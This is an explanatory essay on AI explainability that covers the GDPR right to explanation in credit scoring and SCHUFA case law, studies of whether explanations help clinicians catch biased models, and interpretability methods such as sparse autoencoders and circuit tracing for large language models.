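Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. Article 22(3) lists the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge a decision, but not a right to explanation. On their reading, the duty to give "meaningful information" created only a limited right to be informed, which a company could satisfy by describing in general terms how its system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they thought the question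 was misframed because the GDPR's rights together required explanation in practice.

The EU Court's reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's. The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result for the person concerned. It based this right on the binding text of Article 15, which it interpreted using recital 71. Wachter and colleagues were therefore correct that the recital alone creates no right, but wrong about what the articles require.

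The judgment does not change the limits of the right, which covers only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), first published in 2019, predicted that Article 22 would be little used, because in credit scoring the score in theory only helps a manager decide. An earlier version of the rule, in a 1995 directive, had been a "dead letter" for much of the time it was in force.

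The EU Court had already closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bureau can no longer avoid the GDPR right by pointing out that the bank makes the final choice. But the right does not apply if a loan officer really does weigh the score against other evidence.

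### Counterfactual explanations

The EU Court also suggested a form the explanation could take. In a case like CK's, a court could find it sufficiently clear to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Two of the three scholars had previously denied that the law required explanations. Companies could give the kind they proposed without disclosing their formula.

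Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Call the applicant's data x, the model f and the pass mark t. The computer looks for altered data x′ that

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t.

In words, it looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. The distance d has to combine changes in different units, such as euros and missed payments. A common solution is to divide each change by a typical spread sᵢ for that input and add up the results:

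d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ.

Suppose a lender calculates a score as 2 × income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments, and the pass mark is 50. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and three missed payments scores 60 − 15 = 45 and is refused. The applicant would have passed with either an income of €32,500 or only two missed payments.

The spreads determine which change is smaller. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and missed payments by two, the extra €2,500 of income counts as 2.5/10 = 0.25 and the missed payment as 1/2 = 0.5, so the computer reports the income. If the lender measures the spread only among its poorer applicants, whose incomes vary by €4,000, the income change rises to 0.625 and the computer reports the missed payment. The applicant never sees this technical choice, but it can change the reason they get, as the choice of comparison group can for US notices.

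There are other ways to reach 50 as well.

| Income | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €32,500 | 3 | 65 − 15 = 50 |
| €30,000 | 2 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| €27,500 | 1 | 55 − 5 = 50 |
| €25,000 | 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 |

All four rows are true, and a model with hundreds of inputs would have many more. A company can send several, but someone has to choose which ones. Martens and colleagues' imaginary bank shows how that choice can conceal discrimination.

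Some counterfactuals are also useless as advice, because an applicant cannot go back and make a payment they missed last year. Developers can limit counterfactuals to possible changes, for example by holding age and sex fixed. That produces better advice but may remove the best grounds for a complaint, since an applicant whose sex counted against them would never find out. An explanation meant to help someone contest a decision should therefore include changes that nobody could make.

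Even a complete set of the smallest changes can fail to show how the model decides. A second lender might approve anyone who has an income of at least €32,500 or no more than two missed payments. It would refuse the same applicant and could give the same two counterfactuals. But it would approve someone with an income of €20,000 and two missed payments, whom the first lender would score at 30 and refuse. The applicant can't tell from the counterfactuals which lender they are dealing with.

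It is doubtful, then, that a single counterfactual would satisfy the judgment. The EU Court said only that a national court could accept this kind of information. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A counterfactual covers only the inputs it changes. A careful company would also list all the data it used and give some indication of their weight. If the model is complex, it could use Shapley values to do this.

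### What national courts have made of it

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit bureaus within two weeks of the judgment to warn that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that the explanation must address the individual's own case, and that breaches could lead to fines. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave one credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met the new standard, according to Rijo.

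In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court in Bavaria applied the principle to a claimant who had asked one bank after another for loans of about €3,000 and received only refusals, mostly without reasons. She told the judges she felt like an outcast. In an unusually precise order, the court required the credit bureau to state, for every item of data in her scores, what the score would have been without it.

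This is a kind of counterfactual, but the bureau can't choose which ones to disclose. For the applicant with three missed payments, it would have to report that leaving out any one of them raises the score from 45 to 50. The court also anticipated cases where leaving out a single item changes nothing, as when a model deducts 15 points for missed payments however many there are. The bureau must then group such items and give the score without the whole group.

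The court awarded the claimant €3,000 in damages, partly because an opaque system had left her powerless. It also found that the bureau let people correct their data but had no procedure for contesting the calculation.

Most German civil courts were less receptive. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, a review by the legal scholar Janal (2026), describes "business as usual", with judges finding new arguments for their old positions. The main obstacle for applicants was proving that the bureau's score had determined the bank's decision, because only the bank knew whether it had.

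Austria's supreme administrative court has also required an actual decision. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score in 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, and considered that possibility enough. The supreme court overturned the ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company refused this customer anything.

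Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view on 21 October 2026 but made the proof much easier. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. SCHUFA had sent a man a table of the scores it had passed on to businesses. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answers to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

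The court held that the claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a business his score and that an adverse decision followed at about the same time. Judges will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. If an automated decision took place, a list of data types with ratings from "++" to "–" is not an adequate explanation. SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weighs the data types against each other, and why scores differ so widely. It need not disclose the formula, but it cannot avoid explaining these points by making a general claim of trade secrecy.

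SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals decided that day. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the cases went back to a court in Dresden, which must check whether each score affected a contract. The GDPR also does not require SCHUFA to explain how scientifically sound its scores are, so a person can learn how the bureau calculated their risk without learning whether the calculation predicts anything. A German law on scoring that took effect on 20 November 2026 addresses this point.

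Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), objects that people can now see how the system works only after losing a loan or a flat. The court's position follows from the EU Court's reasoning, since someone who hasn't been subject to a decision has nothing to contest. But people then can't use the right to find a flaw in the scoring before it harms them. They can still inspect their stored data at any time and correct factual errors.

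SCHUFA replaced its scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score uses twelve criteria, and SCHUFA presents it as more transparent. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases that people brought to its advice centres in the following months. Some people's scores had fallen sharply although their finances had not changed, and SCHUFA did not always give a concrete explanation when asked. Because these cases are complaints, they cannot show how common the problem is. They suggest that publishing a short list of criteria is not enough, and that people also want to know what changed in their own case.

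### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right, which covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

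| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The organisation that used the system, such as a bank |
| Must the decision be fully automated? | Yes | No |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

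A bank whose loan officers make the final decision would therefore owe an explanation under Article 86 even where the GDPR requires none. The explanation would have to cover the officer's part as well as the model's, since the right extends to the whole decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

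Under the AI Act, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on its face it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk seem to be among those postponed, and a bank could argue that until they take effect, no system counts as high-risk and no one can request an explanation under Article 86.

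## Hospital models: do explanations help the people who check them?

Doctors who work with a model need its reasons while they can still overrule it, unlike refused applicants, who get theirs after the decision. The best-known medical argument for readable models comes from a US project of the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models, a set of if-then rules, turned out to contain the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

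### The asthma rule

The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides on the same case, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The model had inputs for a patient's history, examination and test results but none for the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care appeared to be a benefit of asthma. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent home patients with asthma, even though such patients had been surviving because hospitals admitted them.

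Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Researchers test a model on past patients whose records were not used to train it, and those with asthma had received intensive care too. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it (both figures are invented). The model's prediction of 5% would match the test records, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs the 20% figure.

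The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma input. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had the same error about asthma but in a single weight that anyone could change.

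Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a more flexible model that people can still read:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the risk points for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of inputs. The algorithm kept ten pairs, so the whole model has 56 graphs. The model adds a patient's points to the constant β₀, and the logistic curve turns the total into a probability. A total of −2.2 means a 10% risk, and a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about a point, raises that to 23%. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model roughly matched the neural network.

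The asthma pattern reappeared, this time as a graph that a doctor could delete or redraw. Deleting the graph makes the model treat asthma as neutral, although asthma is dangerous without intensive care. To redraw it, the doctor has to get the right number from a source other than the data. Graphs for related inputs, such as wheezing, may also contain part of the same error.

The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In the abstract for an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns too, but the rule-based model had no rules about chest pain or heart disease that would have alerted anyone. The researchers had been right to worry about errors they could not see. Another graph showed that no patient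 had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because the records were incomplete. For 91% of patients the rate was entered as 0, a code for "normal or not measured".

This kind of checking becomes harder as models grow. The same team built a model with nearly 4,000 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had more than 4,000 graphs, so the researchers looked at the few that mattered most for one patient at a time. For one high-risk patient, the main factors included 40 earlier hospital stays. A doctor can check that reason easily, but could go through many patients without finding an error like the asthma rule.

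### An experiment with biased models

Caruana's team had time to study their model before anyone used it. Most hospital staff see only a model's output for the patient in front of them, sometimes with a post-hoc explanation. In an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such explanations help staff notice a bad model. The University of Michigan summarised the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

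The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI model's ratings. The model was sound in three of those six cases, and the researchers had made it biased in the rest. According to a copy of the study's registration on the website Syfrah, one biased model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

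About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map laid over the X-ray to show which areas had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. An attentive participant could have seen that the model was using the bones to diagnose a lung infection.

Participants working alone were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

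| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not undo the harm. With a biased model, participants who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

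*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them, cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on the "counterproductive effects" of transparency. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so the figure doesn't support that description. The experiment does show that clinicians can follow a model despite a visible warning. Jabbour's account is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who has never learned that a bright patch over the spine is a warning may ignore it.

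The participants judged written cases in a survey, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask, so clinicians might be more careful on a ward. But the researchers had made the model's bias unusually crude, and a real model's bias would probably be harder to spot.

### What a heat map measures

The heat maps in such studies are saliency maps, a type of feature attribution that marks the parts of an image that matter most to a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for "pneumonia" on an image x, the map gives each pixel the value ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces sharper pictures. Another, Grad-CAM, applies the gradient to the larger features in one of the network's last layers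 and produces a blurry patch.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. Such tests matter because a map that shows a patient's lungs sharply looks like good evidence that the model used that part of the image, even if the map doesn't depend on the model.

- **Randomise the model.** Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and draw the map again. The network now knows nothing, so a map that explained what it had learned should change.
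- **Randomise the labels.** Shuffle the answers in the training data, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map stays the same when the diagnoses attached to a set of scans are random, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

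Some popular methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness. If a model adds up two pixels, one with brightness 5 and one black (brightness 0), using weights 2 and 3, the map is (5 × 2, 0 × 3) = (10, 0). With random weights of −1 and 4, it is (−5, 0). The sign changes, but the bright pixel still stands out and the black one is blank whatever its weight. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a picture of a bird, whose shape remained visible after they had randomised much of the network. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

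*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges these tests by showing that their results depend on the task. If an image contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its outline. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images, so failing the original test does not prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing also proves little, because a map can change along with the model and still misrepresent it, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

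A saliency map that passes technical tests may still not help the people who use it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The map was made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, SmoothGrad maps changed, as they should, when the model was trained on shuffled labels. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they found (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

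### Other people, other tasks

Research outside hospitals shows a similar pattern. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw only its inputs and output. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its answers but made them worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in. This result is also a problem for interpretable models, because the explanation here was the model itself and therefore entirely faithful.

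Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, which is what hospitals use most of these tools for.

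More recent trials also find that the average effect is small, but not all of them find that explanations make people rely more on wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37% of a difficult task right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy. They would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer, which they had been told was right about 76% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 33%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

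Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of how patients understand radiology reports, found cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, but the person switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation may have prompted them to think again. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that people use explanations better when forced by the task to study them.

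The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A study summarised in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and had no significant benefit for experts. If both results hold generally, the less experienced people who benefit most from explanations may also be the most easily misled by them.

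Some favourable results come from experiments that could not have detected harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians trust it more would have improved their results. The paper's authors acknowledge this limitation.

### When the explanation is a citation

Language models can offer a different kind of support by citing the medical literature. A doctor can read the cited source and judge whether it supports the model's answer, although the citation does not explain how the model reached that answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported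 that answer, and could change their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they used the AI's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported it.

| | Source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
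| AI wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking sources was a sensible strategy, because the AI was right 93% of the time when a source supported its answer and 66% of the time when none did. But it left doctors very vulnerable to error when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Such cases were few, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without sources, so it can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations.

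Even when an AI gives no explanation, counting the mistakes doctors share with it can overstate how often they copy it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of the 51 consultations where it gave them misleading advice (57%). When the AI ran unseen in the background, doctors still made the same mistake as it did in 19 of 47 (40%). Some cases mislead both people and software, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

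Doctors may keep relying on a wrong AI even after experience with its errors. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The doctors could see from patients' recoveries that the classification made no difference, and in one experiment that the treatment had no effect. Most still treated the "sensitive" patients more often and rated the treatment as more effective for them.

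### Should testing replace explanation?

If explanations so rarely help clinicians catch errors, hospitals could stop asking for them and rely on evidence that a model works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue for this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They call for rigorous validation, meaning tests of a model's accuracy both where it was developed and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability of models in clinical use. They object to explanations of individual decisions. A heat map over a lung shows which area affected the model's output but not what in that area mattered, so the doctor has to guess whether it was an infection or a shadow.

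Doctors already use some drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and the mechanism of lithium, which psychiatrists have used for decades to stabilise mood, is still uncertain. Trials showed that both helped. Convincing explanations, however, have done serious harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory of how the disease came back, until trials showed that the theory was false. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because people could understand it would miss some diagnoses that the more accurate one would have made.

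Advocates of validation also argue that the pneumonia model was right about what it had learned to predict, the risk of death under the usual care. They say the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. On this view, hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it, and keep checking its results afterwards.

The researchers' diagnosis of the error is good, but they made it because they had read the rule. With a black box, someone would have had to think of asthma unprompted. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have revealed the problem, but it would have harmed patients the model sent home and might still have missed the error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma and their deaths rise from 5 to 20, while better decisions about the other 900 prevent 20 deaths. Total deaths would fall by five, so researchers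 would find the harm only if they counted patients with asthma separately.

The comparison with drugs also weakens when a model moves to a new hospital. A drug works through much the same chemistry everywhere, although patients differ, while a model may depend on how one hospital treats people and keeps its records. If a hospital recorded every patient's heart rate, it would give the pneumonia model values between 40 and 120, a range in which the model had no data. The heart rate graph would reveal this gap, but a successful trial at the first hospital would not. Hospitals could instead repeat the validation at each site and again whenever care changes, which is safer but expensive.

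An advocate of validation had called a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a preference for accurate black boxes could also harm patients, because a model's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. In *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, doctors who received highly accurate advice without explanations still misjudged 29% of cases. Their comments suggest that they wanted reasons when the AI disagreed with them. But the study did not test whether reasons would have changed their minds, and the experiments above suggest that reasons would also have led some doctors to accept wrong advice.

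The argument for validation is therefore strongest against post-hoc explanations that busy clinicians must interpret one patient at a time. It is much weaker against reading a whole model before it can hurt anyone, as Caruana's team did. Researchers can also use such a reading to improve trials, because they learn which groups of patients to watch. But it cannot replace trials, because readers notice only the patterns that look wrong and will miss a false pattern that fits what doctors already believe.

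### What regulators ask for

US law gives developers a reason to make some hospital software understandable. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding.

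The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), so a model that reads chest X-rays, like the one in Jabbour's experiment, is a medical device however good its explanations are. For software that can qualify, the condition assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons will catch the mistakes. Jabbour's and Chanda's results are a reason to doubt this, although both teams tested people on unfamiliar tools in short sessions.

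Medical device regulators ask for information more than for explanations. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under these principles, developers should tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. A developer can follow them with a black-box model, without explaining individual outputs. They build on earlier principles for machine learning, including one that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together. To follow that principle fully, a developer would run an experiment like Jabbour's, with some wrong advice included, before selling the product.

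According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, US law also lets a manufacturer change a device's model without a new submission if it described the changes in a "predetermined change control plan" submitted with its application and the device remains safe and effective. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes. The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft when the agency put the final version on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, which ranks below its priority topics.

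## Large language models: can their reasoning be read?

Caruana's pneumonia model takes 46 facts about a patient and returns one number. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, takes almost any text and returns more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Each step can involve billions of weights.

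The explanation methods that lenders and hospitals use do not suit large language models well. The Shapley formula runs over every group of inputs, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Software can estimate Shapley values from a sample of those groups, but removing words from a question often leaves nonsense, and a model's output on nonsense may have little to do with how it handles the real question. A 300-word reply also consists of several hundred predictions, each with its own list of influential inputs.

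People most want to know how a model reached its answer, and even a perfect list of the inputs that influenced it would not show this. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Feature attribution would probably credit "Dallas" and "capital". A counterfactual would show that replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento". Neither would reveal whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, aims to answer such questions.

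### From neurons to features

While a network processes a token, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called its activation. The activations at one layer form a long list, x, which contains whatever the model has computed by that point. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes the list hard to read one neuron at a time.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. For example, a hypothetical network with two neurons could store three concepts in this way.

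| Concept present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Complaints | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so nobody could give it a sensible name, but the two numbers can still be read together. A French text about bridges produces the sum of the first two rows, (0.5, 0.87), which no other combination of the three concepts produces. But a French complaint about a bridge produces (0, 0), the same as a text with none of the three concepts. Superposition works only while few of the model's concepts are present at once.

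A sparse autoencoder takes advantage of this to recover the patterns without knowing them in advance. It is a separate network that rewrites x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and fᵢ measures how strongly it is present. The sum x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all the other quantities (w, c, b and d) to minimise the average of

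loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rudin's scoring formula contains a similar trade-off between error and size. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching the patterns to match, without making anything sparser.

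*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to errors in computer code or to deception. When the researchers turned features up or down, the model's output changed in matching ways.

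The reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a feature for deception, because a model needs one even to discuss lies.

Feature names are another weak point. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a person or another model has to look at the texts where a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. The guess may describe something that only tends to accompany the real pattern. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to respond to one clear kind of sentence. On a different collection of texts, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds.

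Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a commercial model against which to check an autoencoder's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features, while still capturing about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

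### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for connecting features into a circuit, the chain of steps from a prompt to an answer (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons. Like an autoencoder, it uses sparse features, but it has to reproduce what the neurons pass on to later layers.
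2. Run one prompt through it. Add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and copy the original's attention (the component that moves information from one word to another) without explaining it.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Discard the minor contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting diagram on the original model, by suppressing or swapping features and watching the output.

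The third step is simple arithmetic, because the researchers designed the replacement so that contributions can be added together. Each contribution equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.0 to a feature for saying "Austin". A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and a "Dallas" feature contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, for a total of 3.6. For one prompt, the method turns part of a neural network into something like Maya's scorecard, though even a trimmed diagram often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

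*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features and the sentence about Dallas. As hoped, the diagram contained two steps. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The diagram also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use a memorised shortcut alongside the reasoning.

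The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence than the diagram alone, because predictions based on a wrong diagram would probably have failed.

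The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement is also an imperfect copy. On a smaller model, with prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The corrections in the second step force the two to agree on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

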